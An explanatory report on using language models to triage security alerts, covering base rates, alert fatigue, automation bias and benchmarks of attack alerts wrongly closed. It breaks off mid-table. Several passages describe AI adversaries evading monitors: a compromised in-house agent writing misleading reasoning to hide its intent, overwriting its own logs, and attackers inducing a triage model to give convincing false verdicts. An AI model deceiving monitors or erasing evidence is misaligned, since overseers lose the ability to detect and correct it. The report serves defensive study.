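# Reliability of language-model security monitors against adaptive AI adversaries

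## How security alerts are produced and judged

A security operations centre (SOC) is the team that watches an organisation's computers, networks and applications for signs of attack and responds to any attacks it finds. These systems produce records of their activity, called telemetry. There is too much telemetry for people to read, so software searches it and raises an alert when some recorded activity may be an attack. The team's most junior analysts usually do the triage, which means first deciding whether to close each alert or escalate it for investigation.

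Large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT and Claude, are taking over more of that work. They can read an alert and the records around it in about a minute and give a verdict with reasons in plain English. Teams will find it harder to judge how far to trust those verdicts when the attacker is also an AI system. The attacker's actions produce some of the text the model reads, and an attacker that notices a failure can try something else.

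### From a login to an alert

If an accountant's account signs in from Leeds at 9:02 and again from Singapore at 9:40, each sign-in leaves a record. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Best practices for event logging and threat detection*, which agencies from eight other countries helped to write, recommends that a record include an accurate time, the type of event, a device identifier, the source and destination network addresses and, where they apply, the user's ID and the command that ran. Even a record with all these details does not show who was using the account.

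The simplest kind of detector uses a fixed rule to infer whether activity is malicious. For example, Microsoft's Entra ID Protection, a service that checks sign-ins for signs of account theft, has an "impossible travel" detection. It flags activity in two distant places when the time between them is too short for the journey, such as activity in Leeds followed 38 minutes later by activity in Singapore.

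Other detectors learn what is normal for each user. Microsoft's "atypical travel" detection has a learning period for each new user of 14 days or ten logins, whichever comes first, and ignores places that colleagues regularly sign in from. Another detector looks for unfamiliar devices, browsers and IP addresses, and stays off for at least the first five days of a new account because it has no history to compare with. A learned detector can catch a login that breaks no rule, but its accuracy depends on the user's login history.

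Records and alerts from across the organisation then flow into a central log system, called a security information and event management (SIEM) platform. Some detectors run inside it and others send it their results. According to the Australian Signals Directorate's *Implementing SIEM and SOAR platforms* (2025), much of the work is tedious, such as mapping equivalent field names like `src_ip` and `sourceAddress` across different logs. If only 10 of an organisation's 12 directory servers send their logs, the SIEM misses whatever happens on the other two. Collecting logs centrally lets analysts see evidence from different sources together. An analyst who searches for the accountant's account might find that, ten minutes after the Singapore login, it was used to create an inbox rule that forwards all mail to an outside address.

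*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) separates detection, which turns telemetry into alerts, from screening, which decides which alerts deserve a person's time. Screening cannot recover an attack that no detector flagged, but user reports and proactive hunting through old records can. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) asked security staff what triggers a response from their team, and 86% named alerts from the software that guards individual computers, 78% automated SIEM alerts, 77% user reports and 63% evidence from proactive hunting.

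### Triage and investigation

The accountant's alert is now in a queue. *Experiences of Using Agentic AI to Fill Tooling Gaps*, by Banstola, Al Faisal and Ou, describes what happens next in a university SOC where researchers on the project took jobs as entry-level analysts. A tier-1 analyst (a student at this university) claims the alert, reads its details, looks up the addresses in threat-intelligence services and internal databases, writes down the findings and decides whether to close or escalate the alert. Escalated alerts go to tier-2 analysts, who have wider access to internal systems and know the network better. They work out what happened and what to do about it.

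A tier-1 analyst reviewing the login asks whether the Singapore address belongs to the company's own virtual private network, whether the accountant has used this laptop before, and what the account did afterwards. If the company's network routes some staff through Singapore, the alert was a benign trigger, meaning that it correctly matched its rule but had a legitimate explanation. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) points out that an analyst can dismiss such alerts only after checking the local context. Reading the alert itself more carefully would not settle whether the login was legitimate.

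### What a language model may decide

A language model can do several jobs in this process. As a summariser, it condenses many records into a paragraph or explains an obscure command, and the analyst decides. As an adviser, it also proposes a verdict. Banstola and colleagues built an assistant of this kind that gathers evidence and drafts a report with a verdict of benign or malicious. An analyst reviews the draft and can send the assistant back with further instructions.

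Their assistant is also an agent, meaning a model that can call tools and use each result to choose its next step. Google's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* describes a commercial agent that runs its own log searches, checks addresses and files against threat intelligence, reconstructs which program started which, and gives a verdict, a confidence level and a summary. An investigation takes 60 seconds on average and 20 minutes at most. If the agent rates an alert as low risk at first look, it investigates no further.

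A model used as a filter closes alerts that no person has seen. Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent, for example, resolves alerts it classifies as false positives and leaves the rest open for an analyst. Customers choose which of the supported alert types it handles. The accountant's impossible-travel alert would not be supported on its own, but alerts for suspicious inbox rules and password-spray attacks (trying common passwords against many accounts) are supported in preview.

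The most important difference among these jobs is closure authority, the set of alerts that a model may close without human review. A summariser or adviser has none. The workflow around the model determines this authority, so an agent skilled at searching logs may have none, while a much cruder model may have a lot. Google's *Agentic Automation*, a guide for customers of its security platform, gives an example workflow that closes an alert if the model returns a "false positive" verdict with high confidence, but sends it to an analyst if the confidence is low or medium. This rule turns the model from an adviser into a filter, and because it relies on the model's own confidence, a wrong "false positive" verdict given with high confidence closes the alert without human review.

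*A Unified Framework for Human-AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (Mohsin, Janicke and colleagues, 2025) sets out five levels of autonomy, from manual to fully autonomous, and argues that a SOC should choose the level for each task according to its complexity and risk. That seems right, so an outsider can infer very little about a SOC's exposure from knowing only that it uses AI for triage.

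The main appeal of handing over some authority is that it saves time. Banstola and colleagues worked through eight real tickets twice, once by hand and once with the assistant, and report that the assistant cut the time by about 40%. It more than halved the time on the four tickets they first did by hand, but on the four they first did with the assistant, the totals were nearly equal, at about 42 minutes by hand and 40 with help. Familiarity with a ticket speeds up whichever method comes second, so the true saving probably lies somewhere between these results, and eight tickets are too few to measure it precisely.

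A filter is meant to do more, since it removes alerts from the queue altogether. When Microsoft launched the email version of its agent, it said the agent typically clears over 95% of the suspicious emails users submit, and that at least nine in ten such emails are harmless. Neither figure shows how many of the cleared emails were attacks. Google's published numbers have a similar gap. TechInformed's *Google's SOC agent cuts alert review from 30 minutes to 60 seconds* observed that the company had disclosed alert volume and time saved but no false-positive rates.

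Some form of AI is already common in SOCs. In Crowley's survey of 444 practitioners, which the training organisation SANS Institute published in June 2026, 79% said they use AI or machine-learning tools: 36% within a defined workflow and 43% outside one. The most common approach, at 38%, is to use a vendor's product without customising it. These figures are only an upper bound on the use of language models as filters, because "AI or machine learning" also includes older learned detectors and analysts pasting logs into a chatbot.

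### Counting the errors

Suppose that a model triages 1,000 alerts, of which 20 belong to real attacks. The numbers are invented.

| | Model escalates | Model closes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack alerts | 18 | 2 | 20 |
| Benign alerts | 98 | 882 | 980 |
| Total | 116 | 884 | 1,000 |

Recall is the share of attacks that the model catches, here 18 of 20, or 90%. The miss rate is the remainder, 2 of 20, or 10%. The false-positive rate is the share of benign alerts that the model wrongly escalates, 98 of 980, or 10%. Precision is the share of escalated alerts that belong to real attacks, 18 of 116, or about 16%. Precision is much worse than the other figures because attacks are rare among the alerts.

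The terms are easy to confuse. A triage product's "false positive" label means that the detector raised a false alarm. If that label is wrong, the triage model has made a false negative, and the alert belongs with the two in the top row.

The table also counts alerts, while a security team cares about attacks. The theft of the accountant's account might set off one alert for the travel and another for the forwarding rule. If the model closes the first and escalates the second, an analyst still learns of the intrusion. If it closes both, the theft becomes a lost attack case, meaning an attack that the detectors found but no analyst saw because triage closed all its alerts. The two missed alerts in the table could therefore mean two lost attack cases, one, or none.

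The table omits attacks that never raised an alert. If detectors flag 80% of attacks and triage forwards 90% of those to analysts, a vendor could truthfully advertise the 90% even though analysts see only 72% of all attacks (0.8 × 0.9).

The two kinds of mistake also differ in how a team finds out about them. An analyst investigates each of the 98 wrong escalations, finds nothing and records the result, so by the end of the week the team can calculate its precision from its own tickets. A wrong closure leaves no such record. As Tsegai and colleagues note, a closed alert may receive no further review, and the attack then proceeds undetected. The team may learn of the mistake months later from the damage, or never. It cannot calculate recall from its ordinary work, because it would have to go back and look for missed attacks among the 884 alerts that nobody opened.

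This also skews the feedback. Microsoft's agent keeps an explanation for every verdict, and analysts can correct its verdicts on email alerts and teach it from those corrections. But an analyst has to open a closed incident to disagree with the verdict. A team that adjusts its model based on the errors it notices will mostly be responding to false alarms, and the natural way to reduce those is to close more alerts.

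### Two kinds of adversary

So far the accountant's intruder could be anyone. Two cases need separating, because they leave different evidence.

One kind of adversary is an outside attacker who uses AI, or an AI agent that carries out the attack from outside. It might, for example, use a stolen password to act through the same channels as a legitimate user. Everything it does adds records, and it chooses part of their content. *NLLog* (2026), which presents a detector for anomalous log entries, makes the typical assumption that the attacker can choose values such as file names and network addresses but cannot change the fixed wording that a program puts around them, switch off logging or interfere with the detector. The parts of a record that the attacker fills in are called attacker-writable fields.

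This attacker sees what its own session returns, such as whether the password worked and whether the system asked for a second proof of identity. It does not normally see the alert queue or the model's verdict, although an account that still works the next morning strongly suggests that the activity was not judged malicious. An adaptive attacker, which knows about the defence and changes its behaviour in response, can learn from such hints. The defender sees only the attacker's traffic and its effects, not the planning behind them.

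The other adversary is an AI agent that the organisation itself runs, with a legitimate account and real work such as paying invoices or maintaining servers. It may turn harmful because an outsider has manipulated it or because its own behaviour has gone wrong. In *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces*, Zhang, Yang and Xu (2026) log such agents' actions and outcomes, their reasoning and plans, and the data they exchange with the outside world. A monitor can therefore see reasoning that an outside attacker would not reveal. However, the agent writes that reasoning itself, and Zhang and colleagues warn that a compromised agent may deliberately record misleading reasoning to hide its intent. The agent can also observe more than an outsider can, because its daily work exposes it to the organisation's files, messages and routines, which show it what innocent actions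 look like there.

In both cases the defence assumes that the adversary cannot alter stored records. The Australian Signals Directorate describes changing and deleting logs as a known way for intruders to keep access to a network, and recommends central collection partly for that reason. Its *Information security manual* (2026) requires organisations to protect event logs from unauthorised modification and deletion. For agents, Zhang and colleagues keep the log in an isolated, append-only store. An agent can add entries but cannot read or alter earlier ones, though it can still try to make its record look harmless as it works.

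Many real agents lack even that protection. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most of them keep a simple log file that a malicious add-on or tool can overwrite. An inside adversary can therefore remove evidence as well as write it. The paper proposes letting only the software that runs the agent write to the log, and using storage that is append-only or reveals tampering.

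## Rare attacks, alert volume and the limits of human review

In the invented table above, 20 of every 1,000 alerts belonged to attacks, and about one in six escalations came from a real attack. In a working SOC, attack alerts can be hundreds of times rarer. The share of alerts that belong to attacks is called the base rate. When it is low enough, even a very accurate filter passes on mostly false alarms. Stefan Axelsson applied this result to security monitoring in *The base-rate fallacy and the difficulty of intrusion detection* (2000). The fallacy is judging a detector by how rarely it flags harmless activity while forgetting how much harmless activity there is.

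### Bayes' rule in the alert queue

Suppose that a SOC receives 100,000 alerts a day and ten of them belong to attacks. The base rate *p* is then 0.0001, or 0.01%. A triage model has a recall *r* of 95% and a false-positive rate *f* of 1%, which both sound good. An analyst who opens an escalated alert cares about its precision, the chance that the alert is real. Bayes' rule gives it:

precision = (*r* × *p*) / (*r* × *p* + *f* × (1 − *p*))

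The numerator is the share of all alerts that are attack alerts the model escalates. The denominator adds the share that are benign alerts it escalates by mistake. On average, the model escalates 9.5 attack alerts a day (95% of 10) and 999.9 benign ones (1% of 99,990). Precision is 9.5 out of 1,009.4, or 0.94%, so analysts open about 106 escalations for each real attack alert.

| False-positive rate | False alarms a day | Attack alerts escalated a day | Precision |
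|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 9,999 | 9.5 | 0.09% |
| 1% | 1,000 | 9.5 | 0.94% |
| 0.1% | 100 | 9.5 | 8.7% |
| 0.0095% | 9.5 | 9.5 | 50% |

For half the escalations to be real attacks, the false-positive rate has to fall to about 0.0095%, or one false escalation in every 10,500 benign alerts. Better recall would barely help, because a model that caught every attack but kept the 1% false-positive rate would only raise precision to 0.99%.

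It's easier to see why in terms of odds. Before triage, the odds that an alert belongs to an attack are 10 to 99,990, or roughly 1 to 10,000. An escalation multiplies those odds by *r*/*f*, which is 95 here, raising them to about 1 to 105. Reaching even odds would take a multiplier of about 10,000. Since recall can't exceed 100%, that requires a false-positive rate of 0.01% or less.

Accuracy, the share of all verdicts that are right, is a poor measure at this base rate. A program that closed every alert without reading it would be 99.99% accurate. The model in the example is only 99.0% accurate because it raises a thousand false alarms, whereas the program's only errors are the ten attack alerts it misses.

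The false-positive rate a team can tolerate depends on its alert budget, the number of false alarms its analysts can read in a day. If each escalation takes ten minutes to review (another invented figure), the model's 1,009 escalations take 168 hours, or 21 eight-hour shifts. A team that can read 50 false alarms a day needs a false-positive rate of 0.05%, and about 16% of the alerts it reads will then be real attacks.

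A model that requires stronger evidence before escalating will raise fewer false alarms, but it will usually also dismiss more real attacks. Tsegai and colleagues favor recall instead. They instruct their triage model that finding no related threats in a search is not enough by itself to justify a "false positive" verdict. This helps the model catch real attacks but leaves more alerts for people to review.

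A queue of 100,000 alerts a day is large. *From Hype to ROI* (2026), an economic model of language-model adoption in SOCs, gives a median of roughly 100 a day, with the largest environments approaching 1,000, although it also cites reports of well over 10,000. At 1,000 alerts a day and the same error rates, the SOC would get one attack alert every ten days and about ten false alarms a day. One analyst could read each day's alarms in under two hours. Precision would still be 0.94%, or about a hundred false alarms for every real one, because it depends on the base rate rather than the volume.

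### What SOCs have measured

Few organisations publish their alert logs with a record of which attacks succeeded. *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) uses both from the National Center for Supercomputing Applications at the University of Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person security operations centre (SOC). Its network monitor raised 115.6 million alerts between April 2018 and July 2022. The average was 134,738 a day until August 2020, a period that included heavy scanning by a botnet, and 24,965 a day from December 2020, by which time the SOC had better-tuned rules.

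For the later period, Yang and colleagues sorted the alerts by cause:

| Cause | Share | Alerts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign triggers | 49% | 7.06 million |
| Failed attack attempts | 27% | 3.95 million |
| Unknown | 24% | 3.42 million |
| Successful attacks | 0.01% | 1,114 |
| All alerts | 100% | 14.43 million |

The 0.01% base rate in the worked example is much less certain than the total of 14 million alerts suggests, because all 1,114 attack alerts came from three attacks, and 1,101 of them came from one. In that attack, in November 2021, an intruder got into a database server through an account with no password, then used the server to scan other machines and guess their passwords. Without that attack, there would be 13 attack alerts in 14.4 million, or about one in 1.1 million.

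None of those 1,101 alerts came before or during the break-in. The first came at 3:44 a.m., when the server began scanning, and an analyst recognised the attack and cut the server off at 7:11. Yang and colleagues point out that the SOC might have struggled to detect the attacker if they had stayed quiet after getting in. A base rate counted in alerts therefore depends partly on how conspicuously attackers choose to act.

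Precision depends even more on what counts as an attack. Yang and colleagues reserve "true attack" for a compromise that succeeded or did damage. If failed attempts count as well, the base rate rises from 0.01% to 27%, and the same model, with 95% recall and a 1% false-positive rate, has a precision of 97%. A buyer who sees a high advertised precision should ask whether the "attacks" include password guesses that a firewall had already blocked.

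The measured base rate is also uncertain because a quarter of the alerts are classed as "unknown". Yang and colleagues say these may include failed attempts, benign triggers, false alarms or attacks that the SOC missed. If even a few thousand of these 3.4 million alerts were attacks, the base rate would be several times higher than measured, though still very low.

Most of the routine alerts do not need a language model. From late 2020 the SOC used an automatic blocking system that handled 44.9% of alerts with high-confidence rules and left about 13,800 a day. Even if none of the alerts it handled belonged to a successful attack, removing them would only have raised the base rate from about 0.008% to 0.014%. The remaining alerts are also harder on average, because the system has already handled the obvious ones. A model with a 1% false-positive rate on the whole queue might have a much higher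 rate on the remaining alerts, so it matters which queue a vendor used for its test.

Grouping the alerts would probably help more. The database server raised 1,100 alerts in about four hours, while the average machine raised 0.14 in that length of time. All three of the later attacks also involved unusually rare combinations of alerts on the affected machine. A triage system can use this if it judges a machine's whole day rather than each alert singly. But three attacks, examined after the fact, are too few to show how well this would work, and one of them raised only a single alert.

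Yang and colleagues found that the network alerts could not have revealed four of the 11 successful attacks in the years the alert data cover. All four involved a hijacked user account. Users reported two of them, and other people or tools found the rest. The attackers had stolen a small amount of data such as credentials or meeting notes, sent a few phishing emails or, in one case, mined cryptocurrency. The SOC also had alerts from software on individual machines, which the researchers could not access, so four in 11 is not its overall miss rate.

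Data from a single site can show that such extreme ratios occur in a working SOC and what produces them, but not what ratio is typical. This centre keeps much of its network open so that researchers elsewhere can use its machines, and legitimate connections arrive from all over the world. Yang and colleagues say that their data are biased and may not represent large companies or government agencies.

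A second set of measurements is at least consistent with theirs. *Ruling the Unruly* (Teuwen, Mulders and colleagues, 2025) reports on a commercial SOC in which two customers' networks produced about 30 million alerts and 42 incidents over 390 days, or roughly 700,000 alerts per incident. This ratio overstates what analysts had to read, because it includes alerts from rules that the SOC had switched off for being too noisy. The SOC believes it missed no incidents, but it bases this on its dealings with customers, who may not have noticed every attack either.

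In both datasets, a few sources account for most of the alerts. Teuwen and colleagues found that a minority of detection rules produced most of the alerts, and the vast majority of rules never fired. At the Illinois centre, authorised security tests by outside firms caused 2.7 million of the 7.1 million benign triggers, and logging failures caused another 2.6 million. Better rules could remove many of these alerts before a model or analyst saw them. Teuwen and colleagues argue that machine-learning tools placed at the end of the alert pipeline often fail because the alerts they receive are poor.

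### What analysts mean by a false positive

The common claim that 99% of security alerts are false positives is misleading about the underlying problem. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 from seven SOCs. The number in its title comes from one lead analyst's remark about the team's alarms. When the researchers asked analysts what they meant by "false positives", most of these alerts turned out to be benign triggers, where the rule had worked as written.

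One interviewee described a rule that looks for outdated versions of Java. It finds them correctly, but many companies run a lot of old Java, so the rule floods the SOC with alerts that nobody intends to act on. In another example, a customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table. "Drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data, so every sale set off an alarm. The SOC couldn't turn the rule off because it might catch a real attack.

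The distinction matters for automated triage because the two problems need different fixes. A false alarm in the strict sense comes from a faulty rule or sensor, which an engineer can repair. Dismissing a benign trigger takes local knowledge, which can be hard to get. One analyst described a surge of unusual network traffic that turned out to come from a new security tool. The networking team, which sat next to the SOC, didn't know what was causing it.

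Yang and colleagues had the same problem when labeling their data. They needed two SOC analysts to work through every category of alert, and for some alerts they had to ask users or administrators what had happened. The most persistent "attacker" in the blocking system's records, active on 573 days, was a scanner that a member of the SOC had set up to test the system. Because that person never documented it, a language model would have had trouble identifying the scanner even with access to every log and written record.

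Alahmadi and colleagues also found that analysts had mixed opinions of their detectors. In the survey, 14 respondents agreed that their tools often produce false positives and two disagreed, while opinion was split on whether intrusion detection systems are inadequate. An earlier interview study by Kokulu and colleagues had found that SOC staff did not regard false positives as a major problem. Both samples are small, but analysts who see benign triggers as a normal result of a working detector could easily report frequent false positives without considering them a major problem.

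Practitioners' estimates of the base rate also vary widely. One respondent to the Oxford survey said that one in every 100 alerts they investigated was a real threat, and another said 50 in every 200. These rates are 100 and 2,500 times 0.01%. The gap is probably due partly to earlier filtering, since the respondents were describing alerts they had chosen or received for investigation, and partly to looser definitions of a threat.

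### What false alarms do to the people reading them

Alert fatigue is the loss of attention and trust that people develop after handling many alarms, most of which turn out not to matter. The standard example is the 2013 theft of credit-card data from the American retailer Target. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, a newly installed detector flagged the malware, and Target's SOC in Bangalore passed the alarm to its SOC in Minneapolis, which took no action. They suggest that staff may have been sceptical of the new tool. That is plausible, but nobody can tell from one case whether fatigue was the cause.

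Layman and Roden (2023), in *A Controlled Experiment on the Impact of Intrusion Detection False Alarm Rate*, tested the effect of the false alarm rate directly. They had 52 volunteers at a university, many from computer security courses, act as junior analysts. Every alarm was for "impossible travel", in which a user logs in from two cities apparently too far apart to travel between in the time available. Each alarm showed the two cities, the time between logins, the numbers of successful and failed logins, the type of internet provider and the likelihood that the user was on a virtual private network. Participants had a playbook of guidance and chose whether to escalate each alarm.

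One group saw 25 true alarms and 25 false ones. The other saw 7 true and 43 false, a false-alarm rate of 86%. Participants didn't know which group they were in or learn whether their answers were right. The researchers excluded one participant who failed an attention check, leaving 51.

| | 50% false alarms | 86% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Median sensitivity (recall) | 0.83 | 0.86 |
| Median precision | 0.80 | 0.33 |
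| Median time for all alarms | 13.4 minutes | 18.8 minutes |
| Mean share of decisions correct | 0.75 | 0.76 |

Most of the large, statistically significant fall in precision follows from Bayes' rule, though Layman and Roden also offer psychological explanations, such as participants escalating doubtful alarms to be safe. A person who escalates 78% of true alarms (the first group's mean) and 25% of false ones would have a precision of 0.76 on the first set of alarms and 0.34 on the second, while making decisions in the same way. The two groups were also right equally often. The experiment therefore gives little reason to think that a higher false-alarm rate made people worse at telling true alarms from false.

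People who saw few true alarms took about 40% longer to review the same number of alarms, an average of 21.4 seconds each instead of 15.6. This slowdown doesn't follow from the arithmetic of base rates. Layman and Roden suggest that this group took longer to learn what a true alarm looked like, or put more effort into checking a system that seemed unreliable.

The sensitivity result does not establish that false alarms had no effect. The medians were close, but the mean was lower in the group with more false alarms (0.69 against 0.78), and the difference between the groups fell short of significance (*p* = 0.098). There were only seven true alarms, so each miss lowered a participant's sensitivity by 14 percentage points. The task also took less than an hour, far too short to show the effects of months of false alarms.

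A false-alarm rate of 86%, or one real alarm in seven, is mild compared with the Illinois data, where about one in 13,000 was real. In a phishing experiment that Layman and Roden describe, Sawyer and Hancock (2018) varied the share of malicious emails and found that people became worse at detecting them only when 99% of the emails were harmless. Together, the two experiments suggest that people cope with a moderately high share of false alarms but start to miss attacks when the share is very high. No experiment here has tested a rate near 99.99%, where a participant would have to read about 10,000 alerts to find one attack.

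Older research on alarms had similar results. Layman and Roden cite experiments in which people who were told an alarm was right 25%, 50% or 75% of the time responded to about that share of its warnings. They also cite Dutt and colleagues (2012), who trained one group on alarms that were real 52% of the time and another on alarms that were real 12% of the time, then tested both on a set where 32% were real. The group trained on frequent attacks caught more attacks in the test and raised fewer false alarms. If this carries over to SOCs, a year of reviewing escalations of which 1% are real prepares an analyst poorly for catching an attack.

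Staffing also limits human review. In the 20 years of incident reports studied by Yang and colleagues, more of the attacks with known times began outside working hours than during them, while the SOC's discoveries peaked between 8 and 10 in the morning. The SOC discovered the fewest attacks on Sundays and the most on Mondays. The attackers may have lived in other time zones, but an AI attacker can operate at any hour, and around-the-clock triage is one of the better arguments for using a model.

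Security companies publish much more alarming figures about ignored alerts, but these deserve little weight. In *ИИ-расследователь в центре мониторинга* ("The AI investigator in the monitoring centre"), Antipov (2026) reports a Vectra AI survey of 1,450 security staff, which found that organisations receive nearly 3,000 alerts a day and leave 63% of them unhandled. As Antipov notes, the numbers are respondents' estimates rather than counts from system logs, and Vectra AI sells threat-detection products. "Unhandled" is also hard to interpret, because it includes alerts that a team ignores knowingly, such as old Java warnings, and ignoring those may be harmless.

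### Whether a person can check the model

Humans can't make most of the decisions in a large alert queue, even if the model is meant only to advise. In the worked example, the model closes about 99,000 alerts a day, and looking at each for ten seconds would take 275 hours. People therefore review the alerts the model escalates, and they can catch the attacks it missed only if they also sample the alerts it closed.

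In a smaller queue, people can look at everything, but an analyst who has seen the model's verdict may not notice when it is wrong. Automation bias is the tendency to follow a machine's advice even when one's own evidence should cast doubt on it. Bono (2025), in *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, measured something close to this in a trial of Microsoft's agent for sorting emails that employees have reported as suspicious. Bono works for Microsoft, which sells the agent.

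The trial had 167 outside security analysts, each of whom judged 25 emails. Bono assigned them at random to three groups:

- 52 worked without the agent and saw the emails in random order.
- 56 saw the agent's verdict and reasons for each email, with the emails it had flagged as malicious at the front.
- 59 saw the emails in that same order but did not know that an agent had arranged them.

The emails came from a sample of 93 that Microsoft employees had reported, of which 11 were malicious. The agent had classified all 93 correctly, so Bono had to create errors to study how analysts respond to them. Each error was made by reversing the verdict on an email and borrowing the explanation from a similar email with the opposite verdict. Each analyst's queue contained one harmless email with a "malicious" verdict and one malicious email with a "not malicious" verdict. Analysts who saw the verdicts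 also learned that "malicious" was right about 80% of the time and "not malicious" about 95%.

| Type of email | What the analyst did | With the agent's verdict | Without the agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious, agent right | Judged it malicious | 88% | 82% |
| Harmless, agent right | Judged it harmless | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, agent wrong | Judged it malicious | 54% | 48% |
| Malicious, agent wrong | Judged it harmless | 46% | 17% |

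When the agent wrongly called an attack harmless, analysts missed it 46% of the time, compared with 17% for analysts working alone, a statistically significant difference (*p* = 0.001). A wrong "malicious" verdict had no significant effect. The trial's incentives may explain part of this asymmetry. Analysts earned four points for identifying a malicious email and one for identifying a harmless email, and their pay depended on both score and speed, so they had good reason to spend time on the emails flagged as malicious and hurry through the rest.

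Some of the 29 points may reflect sensible reasoning. Without the agent, 20% of the emails in an analyst's queue were malicious. With it, the analyst knew that only about 5% of those marked "not malicious" would be, and someone who believes attacks are rarer should want more evidence before declaring one. The model's verdict therefore creates another base-rate problem. The order of the emails may also have contributed, because the wrongly cleared email always came after the flagged ones, when an analyst might have been tired or hurrying. An attack that both the model and the analyst miss still gets through, whether the analyst missed it because of bias, sound statistical reasoning or fatigue.

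Bono concludes that the agent should close emails it judges "not malicious" itself, since analysts mostly agree with those verdicts and there is little benefit in showing them the emails. Microsoft's product already works this way. With the agent as a filter, analysts found 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute as the control group when the agent made no errors, and 3.1 times as many in a pessimistic case with more errors and more malicious email. About 83% of the gain in each case came from not having to read the rest of the queue.

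The trial's numbers also support an argument for keeping the human. Analysts who saw a wrong "not malicious" verdict still caught 54% of those attacks, and a filter would have caught none of them. If the agent's recall is 80%, as Bono assumes in the pessimistic case, and analysts confirm 88% of the malicious emails it flags, the filter and the analyst together catch 70% of attacks. If the analysts also read the remaining emails, they would catch about 81%. Analysts without the agent caught 79%. (Bono's own comparison of the filter with unaided analysts found no significant difference in recall after adjusting for experience, so the trial can't rule out that the true gap is zero.)

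Whether those extra catches are worth the effort depends on how often the agent is wrong. In the trial, one in 20 "not malicious" verdicts was wrong, so analysts would find one more attack for about every 37 cleared emails they read. If one in 2,000 were wrong, they would need to read about 3,700 to find one. Bono's recommendation looks reckless at the trial's error rate but reasonable at the lower one. A SOC that has never measured its model's miss rate doesn't know which case applies to it.

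This is a single trial of a single product on phishing emails, and its author's employer benefits from the headline result. The finding about missed attacks is more credible because it goes against that interest, casting doubt on whether customers can rely on analysts to catch the agent's mistakes. The made-up errors came with generic explanations taken from other emails. An attacker who induced a model to give a specific and convincing explanation might mislead analysts more often.

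Analysts make mistakes without a model too. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) gave 12 analysts at a European SOC six real cases from their own systems. The analysts had 30 minutes and their usual tools, but no AI, and classified 83% correctly. On the two cases that were real threats, 19 of 24 judgements were right. The analysts missed or skipped the other fifth, close to the 17% in Bono's control group. A fair test of a triage model compares it with this record rather than with a perfect analyst.

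Their explanations were much worse than their verdicts. Only 22 of the 72 decisions (31%) had both a correct classification and a correct explanation. In one case, 11 of the 12 analysts recognised a false alarm, but only one could say why it was false. Some explained a true alarm by repeating the security software's label. Afterwards, analysts often complained of missing information, although nearly all of what they wanted was in the logs or the asset database. Moosmann and colleagues conclude that the analysts relied on intuition. Intuition may work well enough on familiar alerts, but it is a weak basis for overruling a model that produces a page of fluent reasons for the opposite verdict.

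People do catch a model's errors when checking is their whole job. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response* (Kramer, Rosique and colleagues, 2025), Google security analysts edited 75 incident summaries drafted by Gemini 1.5 Flash, a 2024 model. They reported correcting factual errors to at least some extent in 44% of the drafts. Two other analysts compared the edited summaries with the original human-written ones and preferred the edited ones 77% of the time. Using the drafts cut the time per summary only from 310 seconds to 250, a difference that was not statistically significant. Some participants said that looking for mistakes took more effort than writing from scratch.

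Newer models make fewer such errors, so analysts have less to correct, but they still have to check every draft because they don't know in advance which ones are wrong. Kramer and colleagues also studied closed incidents in which an earlier analyst had already documented the facts. In triage, nobody has done that yet, so an analyst who checks a "benign" verdict properly has to repeat much of the investigation that the model was supposed to make unnecessary.

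Practitioners often raise this burden when they discuss the tools among themselves. Nath, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Like a Hammer, It Can Build, It Can Break*, analysed 892 posts about language models in SOC work from cybersecurity forums on Reddit, written between December 2022 and September 2025. Posters reported gains in speed but complained about unreliable output and the time it took to verify. They mostly described using models for decision support, less often using them in triage with a human in the loop, and rarely giving them full control from start to finish. The researchers couldn't verify who the posters were, and people who post about AI on Reddit are not a random sample of analysts.

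Ndichu and colleagues cite a field study of 45 analysts at one organisation who sent 3,090 queries to GPT-4 over ten months. The analysts most often wanted help understanding a command (31% of queries), and another 22% of queries were about writing or editing text. They seem to have judged for themselves whether activity was malicious. However, if the model explains an attacker's command wrongly, the analyst may still reach the wrong verdict.

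Errors that analysts notice appear to be common. In the SANS Institute's 2026 AI survey of 536 IT and security professionals, two-thirds said that AI guidance had misdirected them at least once in the past year, and 9% said more than twenty times, according to Help Net Security's *The best defense against AI attacks turns out to be a skeptical human*. These self-reports don't include how often the guidance was right, so they can't be used to calculate an error rate. They also omit errors that analysts never noticed.

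## How well language models triage alerts when no one is deceiving them

A triage model will close some alerts about real attacks even when nobody is trying to fool it. Published estimates of how often this happens range from almost never to 70% of attack alerts. Some models are better than others, but much of that range comes from differences between the tests, especially whether the model has to find the evidence itself.

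### When the model must find the evidence

Tsegai and colleagues built ALERT-BENCH, a test that comes close to a tier-1 analyst's job. They took four days of telemetry from a public research dataset, during which an intruder attacks a web server, and replayed it through Wazuh, a free SIEM. The model starts with one alert. It can search the SIEM for related alerts, events involving the same user or address, and unusual patterns. It must then escalate the alert or close it. The dataset records which events belonged to the attack, but the model can't see those labels.

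Of the sample's 1,247 alerts, 225 belong to the attack and 1,022 are benign. Nearly all of the 225 come from the attack's early stages. The intruder set off 126 by requesting long lists of guessed page addresses to see which existed, and 94 by scanning for weaknesses in WordPress, the software behind the website. The largest benign group is 433 successful logins to a mail server.

Tsegai and colleagues ran the same model, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 from April 2025, in five different arrangements on every alert. (The counts for ReAct and Self-Refine below follow from other figures in their paper.)

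| Approach | How it works | Attack alerts closed |
|---|---|---|
| Direct-Prompt | Makes up to three searches, then decides | 91 of 225 (40.4%) |
| Self-Refine | Investigates and decides, then criticises and revises its decision | 115 of 225 (51.1%) |
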